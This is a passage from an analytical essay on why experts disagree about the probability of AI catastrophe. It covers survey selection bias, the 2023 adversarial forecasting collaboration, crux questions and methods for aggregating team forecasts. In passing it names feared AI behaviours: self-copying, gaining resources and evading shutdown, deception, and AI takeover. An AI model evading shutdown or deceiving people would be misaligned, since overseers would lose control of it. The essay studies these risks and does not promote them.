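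The largest recent study of risk specialists also has the problem that its experts were volunteers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and answer again, in this case for up to three rounds. Assuming that organisations and governments did nothing new about AI, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, though the study set a low threshold for "catastrophic". They gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to "dangerous capabilities", such as deception and weapons design.

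The organisers invited 826 people by email or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 took part. The other 109 panellists, or 40%, therefore came through professional contacts or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. The study lists several limitations. Experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than experts in general, and the panel has no record of accurate forecasting. Participants also rated the severity only of risks within their own specialism, where they may be especially worried.

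Some evidence goes against that last worry. People's overreliance on AI ranked eighth when the whole panel chose its top concerns from all 24 risks, but twentieth in the severity ratings, which only specialists gave.

The survey of published AI researchers, whose median was 5%, should suffer least from this, because it invited people based on their publications, not their interest in risk. But Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics who tie the survey to effective altruism. Katja Grace, who led it, answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments. Who responded to the survey matters more to its reliability than her politics.

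Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, answers part of that objection well. Its *FAQ* reports that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the last page. Even if the people who dropped out or skipped the question were the least worried, the true median would be the 45th percentile of the answers given, which is also 5%.

This calculation leaves out researchers who didn't answer the survey. Only 17% of those invited replied to the 2022 edition. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If these researchers were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, they would make up 25% of the field instead of 40%, which is still a large share.

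### Which arguments reach people

Selection also affects which arguments people encounter. In 2023, Nuño Sempere, who forecasts with Lifland's team Samotsvety, gave this as a reason to be uneasy about very high estimates, such as 80% by 2070. He argued that some arguments are more likely than others to be discovered and passed on, so even a reader who fairly weighs every argument they encounter can reach the wrong conclusion.

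Suppose there are ten reasons to expect doom, each of which should multiply the odds by 1.5, and ten reasons not to, each of which should divide them by 1.5. Someone who knew all twenty would stay at her starting estimate, say 5%. But people who fear a catastrophe spend their careers looking for reasons to fear it, and find nine of the ten. People who don't fear it mostly work on something else, so they find only four. A careful reader of everything in print then sees five more arguments for doom than against, which multiplies her odds by 7.6 and raises her estimate to 29%, even though neither she nor anyone she read has made a mistake in reasoning.

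An unanswered objection isn't necessarily sound, though. Gowers describes the debate as layers, with newcomers' arguments at the bottom, the usual replies above them, then replies to those, and so on. He admits that until recently his own arguments against the danger came from the bottom layer. If most sceptics are in that position, the worried side may have more arguments simply because it has done better work. To distinguish this explanation from Sempere's filter, somebody would have to pay capable people to build the reassuring case as thoroughly as others have built the alarming one.

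The imbalance is smaller in public conversation than Sempere's point might suggest. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests said about AI on nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, from 2018 to March 2026. They counted 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and 87 optimistic ones. Across all AI topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, perhaps because pessimists felt they needed to justify their views more.

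### Why some experts may be too calm

Selection also lowers estimates. In the example of the 1,000 graduates, the people who build AI had a median estimate of 1%, compared with 5% for the pool they came from. Someone who thinks a technology has a 50% chance of killing everyone is less likely to want a job speeding it up. Selection therefore biases surveys of company engineers downward, just as it biases surveys of safety researchers upward.

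Working at an AI company may push estimates down further. Staff earn salaries and often shares that depend on the product, and it is easier to go to work if the product seems safe. Those who become very worried can leave, as an Anthropic researcher did in protest in September 2026, and each departure slightly lowers the average level of worry among the remaining staff.

Field's results fit this weakly. His industry respondents agreed more than the academics did that catastrophic risks are overstated and that future AIs will be mere tools. But there were apparently only 14 of them, and they were the group least inclined to say that safety work wastes time. Some people join AI companies because they fear what the companies might build, and Hubinger's estimate shows that working at one doesn't guarantee a low number.

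The two distortions don't cancel out. Nobody has measured either, and a combined median for safety researchers and company engineers would depend mostly on how many of each the organisers invited.

### What knowledge of AI can settle

The podcast study gives the best indication of how much of the disagreement technical knowledge could resolve. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort them into types, such as current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, over 9,000 pairs, and looked for points where the two contradicted each other. They were most interested in "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all their others.

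| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The guests spoke more about present facts than about anything else, but those facts accounted for less than a fifth of their fundamental disagreements. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate is close to 100%, agree on the current state of the technology and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many good AIs could contain the damage from a bad one. LeCun thinks countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs. Yampolskiy thinks that history is no guide when people may not survive the first failure.

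One host chose the guests, and many of them gave no probability, so the percentages don't show how much of the numerical spread each type of premise explains. Human reviewers accepted without reservation 196 of the 200 argument extractions they checked from the language models, but they did not check how the disagreements were sorted into types. Still, the result is consistent with the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, where the experts forecast AI's test results better, since close knowledge of the technology should improve such forecasts.

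An expert's estimate deserves more weight when it depends on how quickly AI will improve or what today's systems can do. But much of a p(doom) depends on how people and governments will respond, and on whether anyone can control a system far more capable than its makers. Nobody has observed such a system, and LeCun and Hinton, who know the technology as well as anyone, have reached opposite conclusions about whether it could be controlled.

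## What is left when forecasters argue for months

If neither forecasting skill nor knowledge of AI explains much of the spread, the two sides may not have argued for long enough, though four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament hardly changed either group's mind.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) collected explanations from readers and participants. Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Damien Laird, a participant, wrote that his team commented and messaged less as the tournament went on. McCluskey, the worried superforecaster, noticed no experts who knew much about machine learning.

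A participant who disagreed with McCluskey about the danger made a similar complaint about the worried side, saying that most of them had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious critiques of their case. Not everyone joined the argument. A biology expert admitted to having little to contribute on AI and going along with everyone else's predictions.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

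The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with the 22-person project that Karger described. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The eleven concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

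Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

The participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics read background material on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

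The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In log-odds, the gap between the two medians shrank from 5.8 to 5.3.

Even that small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to pay attention. Another of the six went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AIs take over without killing everyone, which the question did not count. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change.

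### Engagement and understanding

Ignorance of the other side's arguments does not explain this result well. In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and the lists largely matched. Sceptics listed the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment and the commercial pressure to be careless as arguments for concern. Concerned participants listed the difficulty of killing everyone and the number of steps that extinction would require as arguments for scepticism.

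The concerned group argued that survival would need many things to go right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics left this argument out when they described the concerned position. The omission matters because Kokotajlo gave the same reasoning for his 70% estimate.

Summarising an argument is a limited test of understanding it, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that deeper understanding might take longer. They call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" fits better, because the concerned participants put in far fewer hours than the sceptics, and three of the eleven said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics.

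### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate. Suppose someone puts doom at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance that an AI will cause some serious incident by 2030, and says she would then move to 10%. Her present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is:

0.03 = 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × x

So x is 0.015 / 0.85, or about 1.8%. If she says she would stay at 3% after a few years without the incident, she is contradicting herself, because the absence of the incident is also evidence.

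The value of information measures how much she should expect to learn from the answer, as the expected improvement in her logarithmic score. At 3%, her expected score is 0.03 × ln 0.03 + 0.97 × ln 0.97, or −0.135. Once she knows whether the incident happened, it averages −0.124, so the question's value is about 0.011. Knowing for certain whether doom was coming would raise her score to zero, a gain of 0.135, so this question provides about 8% of the largest possible gain.

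An event must be both plausible and important to score well. If she gave the incident a 1% chance instead of 15%, but her probability of doom would still move to 10% if it happened, the question would be worth only 0.4% as much as an oracle.

The averaging rule also limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% would be inconsistent to see more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. One sceptic in the study had put the catastrophe at one in 100 million but saw a 50% chance of changing that estimate within seven years, almost certainly upwards. An estimate you expect to rise is already too low, and when the sceptic noticed this problem during the study, they raised theirs tenfold. They later made another tenfold increase, they wrote, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

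### Short-term expectations

If the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, learning what happens by 2030 should bring their estimates closer together. The organisers and participants produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned the best into 33 questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the long-run risk if it happened.

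The table gives the median estimate of the chance of each event by 2030, then the median estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't. One person's two conditional estimates, weighted by the chance of the event, should average to their overall estimate of catastrophe, but these figures need not, because each is a separate median.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: if it happens / if not |
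|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AIs can copy themselves, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster reaches 5% for AI extinction | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
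| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The most useful question for closing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AIs can copy themselves, gain resources and evade shutdown. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

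Rosenberg and colleagues work through a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, puts the probability of the catastrophe at 0.2% and would move to 0.22% if the testers found these abilities. Yael puts it at 22.9% and would move to 30.5% if they did and 19.4% if they didn't. The two are now 22.7 percentage points apart, and would be about 30 apart after a positive finding and 19 after a negative one. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to shrink by 5.35%, or about 1.2 points, when they weight each result by how likely the pair think it is.

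So the gap shrinks mainly because Yael's estimate would fall if nothing happened, and a positive finding would move this pair further apart. In log-odds, they are 5.0 apart now and would be 4.8 apart after the reassuring result.

Answering some questions would, on average, widen the gap. If the five alignment researchers don't become less worried, the concerned participants will become more worried, while the median sceptic doesn't care what those researchers think. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. People may reasonably assume that whatever persuades a thinker they trust would persuade them too, so this needn't be conformity.

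Six questions had no informational value for the median member of either group. They included whether US growth would reach 4% and whether the government would require tests before companies release AI models.

The 5% is the effect of learning the answer to one question, but all the questions will be answered by 2030. Nobody asked the participants how they would react to several events together, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap short-term news could close in total. The effects probably overlap, because if AIs evade shutdown, other alarming events are also more likely.

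People's predictions of their own reactions were also unreliable. One question asked about two separate events in which AIs kill large and growing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant expected their estimate to be 37% if this happened. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, which was below the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants often expected new policies to change their views very little, but political attention to AI was the most common reason they gave for lowering their estimates during the study.

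### Questions from expert interviews

Perhaps the organisers had not found the best questions. For a related study, *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees named events that would raise or lower their estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and chose the most important ones. The researchers offered $1,000 for ideas that led to the most valuable questions, and wrote 75 precise questions from the interviews.

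Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of these questions alongside ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites. Nine of the thirteen interview questions were more informative than any of the popular ones. The interview questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative question, about whether AI causes mass deaths by 2050 and the response is ineffective, had 6.3% of the value of an oracle, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

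The popular questions were an easy standard to beat, since forecasting sites don't choose questions for how informative they are about extinction. The ratings also came from only eight people, who made some of their forecasts in under a minute. Still, the interviews produced better questions, though even the best would remove less than 10% of the typical rater's uncertainty. As in the adversarial collaboration, superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about whether anyone had managed to align an advanced AI.

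### Longer-term expectations

The groups gave much closer estimates when they looked beyond 2100 and counted milder disasters as well as extinction. The organisers asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in how people rate their lives.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
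| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The rows are separate medians and don't sum. The groups were 5.3 units of log-odds apart on existential catastrophe by 2100, but only 1.9 apart on these outcomes by 2100 and 0.4 apart over the thousand years. The last figure is weak evidence of a shared view, since someone with no idea about the next millennium would also give a middling number. The drop from 5.3 to 1.9 is more informative, because the deadline is the same and only the outcomes differ.

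The sceptics also expect powerful AI. Their median chance that by 2100 AI will outdo humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental tasks was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected robots to lag behind software and some important tasks to still need people. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

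One participant, whose own p(doom) is 20–30%, says people who cite the study routinely misread 0.12% as the superforecasters' probability of doom. The same participant puts literal extinction below 5%, and recalls that many sceptics expected AI to be enormously important but thought extinction unlikely. The question covered permanent collapse as well as extinction, but if AIs seized power, kept ten million people alive and ran a booming economy, that would not count.

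A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk from an AI takeover. Quadrupling the sceptics' figure would still leave it below 0.5%, so the wording cannot explain most of the gap. The organisers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which would not require hunting down the last survivors. The sceptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%, still 3.8 units apart in log-odds.

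A more basic problem with the 0.12% is that the organisers chose these people for their low estimates. The median for all the tournament's superforecasters was three times as high.

The sceptics also didn't find their own estimates reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity.

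### Worldviews as priors

The remaining explanation is that the groups have different worldviews that extend beyond AI. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants thought AI too unusual for past rates to be much help. Both groups argued that a long chain of events is unlikely, but sceptics applied this to extinction and concerned participants to survival. Alexander and Kokotajlo differ in the same way.

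In probability terms, much of a worldview is a prior, the probability someone holds before considering the particular evidence. Evidence multiplies odds, so two people who agree on the strength of every argument shift their log-odds by the same amount after hearing them all. The gap between their log-odds stays the same, even if they understand each other perfectly.

A person's burden of proof is the strength of evidence they need to reach a given estimate. To reach 20%, a sceptic who starts at 0.12% needs evidence about 208 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one, while someone who starts at 20% needs none. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old will die out this century, while concerned participants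 thought it was the claim that humans will go on living safely alongside something smarter than they are.

Each starting point can produce a number close to its group's median. If humans have survived 2,000 centuries, a standard rule for events that have never happened (one divided by two more than the number of trials) gives a risk of about 0.05% for the next century. If we assume, for illustration, that a quarter of species die out when a much more intelligent one arrives, an 88% chance of powerful AI by 2100 gives a risk of 22%.

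Someone unsure which comparison to use should take a weighted average of their estimates, and the larger estimate will make up most of the result. Giving the comparison with other species a weight of 5% brings the total to 1.1%. To stay at 0.12%, she must give it a weight of about 0.3%, which means rejecting the analogy with great confidence.

A sceptic can reply that the analogy with humans driving related species to extinction deserves a much lower probability, because people design AIs and decide which ones to use, whereas no other species designed humans. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5%, partly because the record of those extinctions was less bleak than they had expected.

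The tournament's results fit this account. Alexander noted on Astral Codex Ten that superforecasters and experts gave similar answers where there was clear past data, as with global warming, and disagreed about things that had never happened. Plentiful data outweigh people's priors, but estimates for an unprecedented event depend mostly on those priors.

A preference for theory may come from the position a forecaster is defending rather than from temperament. Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that sceptics can simply point to history, since nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that kills everyone, while anyone predicting a break with history needs a theory to explain why it will happen. A superforecaster who had taken part in the tournament agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, even when there is a good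 reason for making them. He added that if such an argument fails to persuade careful people after many hours, its supporters should trust it less.

A participant objected that the organisers had picked these superforecasters because they disagreed. One of the superforecasters answered that the tournament's larger group had not been picked that way and had not changed its forecasts either. That is a fair reply, but the concerned participants could make the same point, since the sceptics' arguments hardly changed their forecasts.

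It is also unclear whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments in general, because nobody tested the two groups on an unrelated subject. If the concerned group trusts such arguments only about AI, as one commenter suspected, the two groups may differ because it is making an unjustified exception for an idea it is attached to.

Different priors cannot fully explain the disagreement, because participants also disagreed about what the evidence would mean. One question asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. If such growth happened, ten of the 22 participants would worry more about AI, eight would worry less and four wouldn't change their minds. Even the concerned group split six to five. Some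 thought a boom would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close, so the same evidence could move them further apart.

### Since the study

The participant who complained about misreadings also guessed that AI's progress since 2023 would have raised the sceptics' estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's later surveys show little sign of such a rise, though they polled different people about a different event. Superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 barely rose between 2022 and 2026, even though AI progress had exceeded their forecasts.

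The sceptics had predicted roughly this reaction. In 2023, the median sceptic gave a 19% chance that AI would reach a set level of forecasting skill by 2030, and would have raised their estimate of AI doom only from 0.1% to 0.2% if it did. By February 2026, the median superforecaster in the institute's expert panel expected AI to beat a benchmark set by superforecasters by 2028, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* from Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project. The two questions may use different tests, but superforecasters now expect something that most of the sceptics thought unlikely, and their view of how dangerous AI is seems to have changed little.

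Most of the 2023 questions resolve in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether the people who forecast best over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks. If one group has clearly been more accurate, its opponents will have a reason to trust its other judgements more. But the participants said that most of the events in these questions would barely change their estimates for 2100.

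## What a team's lowest estimate adds to its forecast

Months of argument can leave a team as divided as it began, so a team that wants to publish one number has to combine estimates that still disagree. Take an invented team of five people who have agreed on a definition of doom and a deadline. They put its probability at 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. Call the member at 20% Nina. The team's aggregate depends on the rule they choose and on whether they count her:

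| Rule | All five | Without Nina |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 48% | 55% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 47.3% | 55.3% |
| Median | 50% | 55% |

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the five members' odds together and takes the fifth root. Averaging their log-odds gives the same answer, and according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) that is perhaps the most natural way to think of it. Here the log-odds are −1.39, −0.41, 0, +0.41 and +0.85, and their average is −0.11, which is a probability of 47.3%.

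Including Nina's estimate lowers the team's forecast by five to eight points, depending on how the team combines its estimates. If it uses the mean, the forecast falls from 55% to 48%, so the team no longer considers doom more likely than not. Her marginal contribution is how much better or worse the forecast is with her estimate than without it.

### Disagreement and the error of the average

An average always has a smaller squared error than its members have on average, unless they all agree. Write p for one member's estimate, m for the team's mean and y for the outcome, which is 1 if doom happens and 0 if it doesn't. A member's error, p − y, is her distance from the mean plus the mean's own error:

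(p − y)² = (p − m)² + 2(p − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now average this over the team. The middle term disappears because the distances above and below the mean cancel out. The first term becomes the variance of the estimates, so:

squared error of the mean = members' mean squared error − variance of their estimates

If doom doesn't happen, the five squared errors are 0.04, 0.16, 0.25, 0.36 and 0.49, which average 0.26. Subtracting the variance of the estimates, 0.0296, leaves 0.2304, or 0.48². If doom does happen, the squared errors average 0.30, and subtracting the same variance leaves 0.2704, or 0.52².

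Krogh and Vedelsby derived this identity in 1994, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, to explain why combining several networks helps. They pointed out that one can calculate the variance without knowing the right answer. For AI doom, the variance is the only term that a team can calculate exactly today.

Adding Nina more than doubles the variance, from 0.0125 to 0.0296, but does not necessarily improve the forecast. If doom happens, she also raises the members' mean squared error from 0.215 to 0.30, which adds five times as much to the team's error as the extra variance subtracts. The identity shows that more diverse groups are more accurate only when the groups being compared have the same average member error, though according to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), people sometimes leave out that condition.

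*Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a LessWrong post, objects that the identity is a tautology, which would hold even if the "estimates" were the brightness of fireflies. The identity also depends on squaring the errors. If the penalty is instead the square root of the error, and a group's members all miss in the same direction, the penalty for their average estimate is larger than their average penalty. Forecasters of a yes-or-no event always miss in the same direction, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and their estimates lie in between. If doom doesn't happen, the square-root penalties of Nina's team average 0.680, and the penalty for the team's average estimate of 48% is 0.693.

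The square-root penalty is a bad way to score probabilities, because someone who believes the probability is 20% would expect to do best by saying 0%. The Brier score and the logarithmic rule both reward honest estimates, and under both the mean scores better than the individual estimates do on average. The objection that the identity is a tautology is harder to answer, because the identity holds for any five numbers and so can't show that Nina knows anything.

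### When the lowest member helps

Including Nina's estimate lowers the team's mean from 55% to 48%. Under the Brier score, the forecast closer to the true probability has the better expected score, so including her estimate improves the expected score exactly when the true probability is below 51.5%, the midpoint of the two means.

The table gives the part of the expected score that depends on the forecast, which is its squared distance from q, for four possible values of q:

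| True probability | Nina alone | Mean without Nina | Mean with Nina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.2025 | 0.1444 |
| 46% | 0.0676 | 0.0081 | 0.0004 |
| 51.5% | 0.0992 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 70% | 0.2500 | 0.0225 | 0.0484 |

Nina, at 46%, is the worst forecaster on the team. Her estimate is 26 points off, while the member at 70% is 24 points off. But including her estimate reduces the error of the team's mean from nine points to two. So a poor forecaster can still improve the team's forecast if her error is in the opposite direction from everyone else's.

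The break-even point is below the others' mean by the gap between that mean and the lowest estimate, divided by twice the size of the team. For Nina this is (55 − 20) / 10, or 3.5 points, so including her estimate improves the team's mean if the other four are, on average, more than 3.5 points too high. If they are too high by less than that, a weight of one fifth is too much for her estimate, but a smaller weight would still help. Likewise, including the member at 70% improves the mean whenever the true probability is above 45.25%. If it is between 45.25% and 51.5%, leaving out either member would make the mean less accurate.

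The team can't use this test directly, because it requires knowing q. If the other four trust their own 55%, they will expect Nina's estimate to make the forecast slightly worse, while she will expect it to help. The four can usefully ask whether something could have pushed all their estimates a few points too high, such as having joined the team because they were already worried.

They won't learn much from the outcome either. Including Nina improves the team's Brier score from 0.3025 to 0.2304 if doom doesn't happen, and worsens it from 0.2025 to 0.2704 if it does. But if doom means extinction, no one will be there to record the second result, so the measured contribution of the team's lowest member can only be positive.

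All this assumes that the five people are answering the same question, and on a real team they may not be. Alexander's 20% left out oligarchy, while Kokotajlo's 70% apparently included it. On a broader definition, Alexander's own figures come to about 44%. If Nina's 20% also answered a narrower question, and she would say 44% to her colleagues' question, the team's mean would be 52.8%. More than two thirds of her apparent effect on the team's mean would then come from the wording, and her estimate would no longer be the lowest.

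Comparing a team's forecast with and without one member can also mislead when two members give similar estimates. Suppose a second person at 20% joins Nina's team and the true probability is 46%. The mean of all six estimates is 43.3%. Without one of the two low members it is 48%, which is closer to the truth, so each seems to do slight harm. Without both it is 55%, which is much further from the truth. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, therefore propose a second measure alongside the leave-one-out test. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, to average a member's contribution over all the smaller teams she could have joined. Their examples are models that forecast COVID-19 deaths. A follow-up, *modelimportance* (2026), stresses that a model that performs well doesn't necessarily contribute much to a group.

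### Errors that the team shares

The calculation so far covers one question. Over many questions, the benefit of averaging depends on whether the members make the same mistakes. In his slides, Scott Page of the University of Michigan, who uses the variance identity to argue for diverse groups, splits a crowd's expected squared error into three parts: the square of the members' average bias, their variance divided by n, and their covariance multiplied by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of members.

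Averaging does nothing about the bias. If all five members tend to be ten points too high, so does their mean. For the rest, suppose that each member's errors have variance s² and that any two members' errors have correlation r. The last two parts then add up to:

s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With five members and independent errors (r = 0), the variance of the average is 0.2s², 80% less than one member's variance of s². With a correlation of r = 0.6, it is 0.68s², only 32% less. Adding more people barely helps at that correlation, since even an unlimited number would reduce the variance by only 40%.

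The five members are equivalent to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 1.7. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this "effective number" to the statistician Leslie Kish's work in 1965. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) called the resulting limits on precision "remarkably low".

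A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some groups of forecasters. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measured an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of models that forecast COVID-19 cases in the United States. The models fell into a few families, with higher correlations within each family, and they used mostly the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Between April 2020 and November 2021, the official combined forecast of 28 models had 66% of the error of a naive rule that repeats the latest figure. The median model had 87%, so using the combination was much better than picking a model at random, but the best single model did almost as well as the combination, with 67%.

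A new member improves a team's forecast much more when her errors are less correlated with the others'. If four people's errors each have variance s² and correlate at 0.6, the variance of their mean is 0.70s². A fifth person of the same kind lowers it to 0.68s², while an equally accurate person whose errors are independent of theirs lowers it to 0.49s². The independent person would still improve the mean if the variance of her errors were anything less than 6.3 times theirs, which corresponds to typical errors about two and a half times as large. But Krogh and Vedelsby note that a member can be so inaccurate, or so closely correlated with the rest, that the best weight for her is zero.

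In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, for example, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used five AI models to forecast 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament. They allowed each team a total of five forecasts, tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing these among the models, and then measured how much the best team's score fell when they excluded each model. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but it was the hardest to replace. Excluding it lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could stand in for the other. These differences are small, and the researchers chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the sizes of the differences.

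It is tempting to conclude that Nina is her team's Grok 4, since her number is the furthest from the rest. But Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, distinguishes a mere spread among estimates from weakly correlated errors, and only the second makes averaging work well. The team's visible spread, a variance of 0.0296, is compatible with very different amounts of shared error. If the members have no overall bias, there are at least these two possibilities:

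| Correlation between members' errors | Typical error of one member | Typical error of the team's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 points | 9 points |
| 0.6 | 30 points | 25 points |

In both cases the members' estimates would be about as far apart as those of Nina's team. A mistake that all five members share shifts their estimates together without changing the gaps between them.

One low estimate therefore doesn't show that Nina thinks independently. She may have read the same reports as her colleagues and made the same mistakes, but trust long arguments less. Better evidence would be that she had formed her estimate before joining the team, used different sources, or given both higher and lower estimates than theirs on other questions. There is fairly good evidence of this kind for Alexander, whose estimate was about the same before he worked on *AI 2027*. He had reached it after reading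 the much lower forecasts from the 2022 tournament, so he probably shares some of the superforecasters' errors, which his colleagues may not have made.

### Rules that shrink or enlarge a low number

Teams can choose a rule that gives Nina less influence or more. The differences are small at 20% but become enormous if she gives a very low number:

| Rule | Without Nina | Nina says 20% | Nina says 1% | Nina says one in a million |
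|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 55% | 48% | 44% | 44% |
| Median | 55% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mean after dropping the highest and lowest | 55% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 55% | 47% | 32% | 7% |

Trimming drops the most extreme answers and averages the rest. Nina's estimate still affects the result after it is dropped. With her on the team, the rule drops her 20% and the 70%, and the remaining 40%, 50% and 60% average to 50%. Without her, it would drop the 40% and the 70%, and the remaining 50% and 60% would average to 55%. Her presence lowers the forecast by the same five percentage points whether she says 39% or one in a million.

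Trimming protects a team from careless answers, but it also removes an extreme answer when that answer is the only one that reflects different evidence. A member who doesn't share the team's errors is more likely to give an estimate at the edge of the team's range, where trimming will remove it.

The geometric mean of odds, by contrast, lets one very low number outweigh four people near 50%. If Nina said exactly zero, as seven participants in the 2022 tournament did, the aggregate would be zero whatever her colleagues thought. An estimate of one in a million might be well founded, but people find it hard to tell a probability that low from one in ten thousand, and the team's forecast would depend on which she gave.

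In the forecasting tournaments analyzed in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), the median generally beat the mean, apparently because it is less sensitive to outliers. This supports limiting the influence of outliers somewhat on ordinary questions, but it doesn't show that outliers are wrong about doom.

#### Extremising

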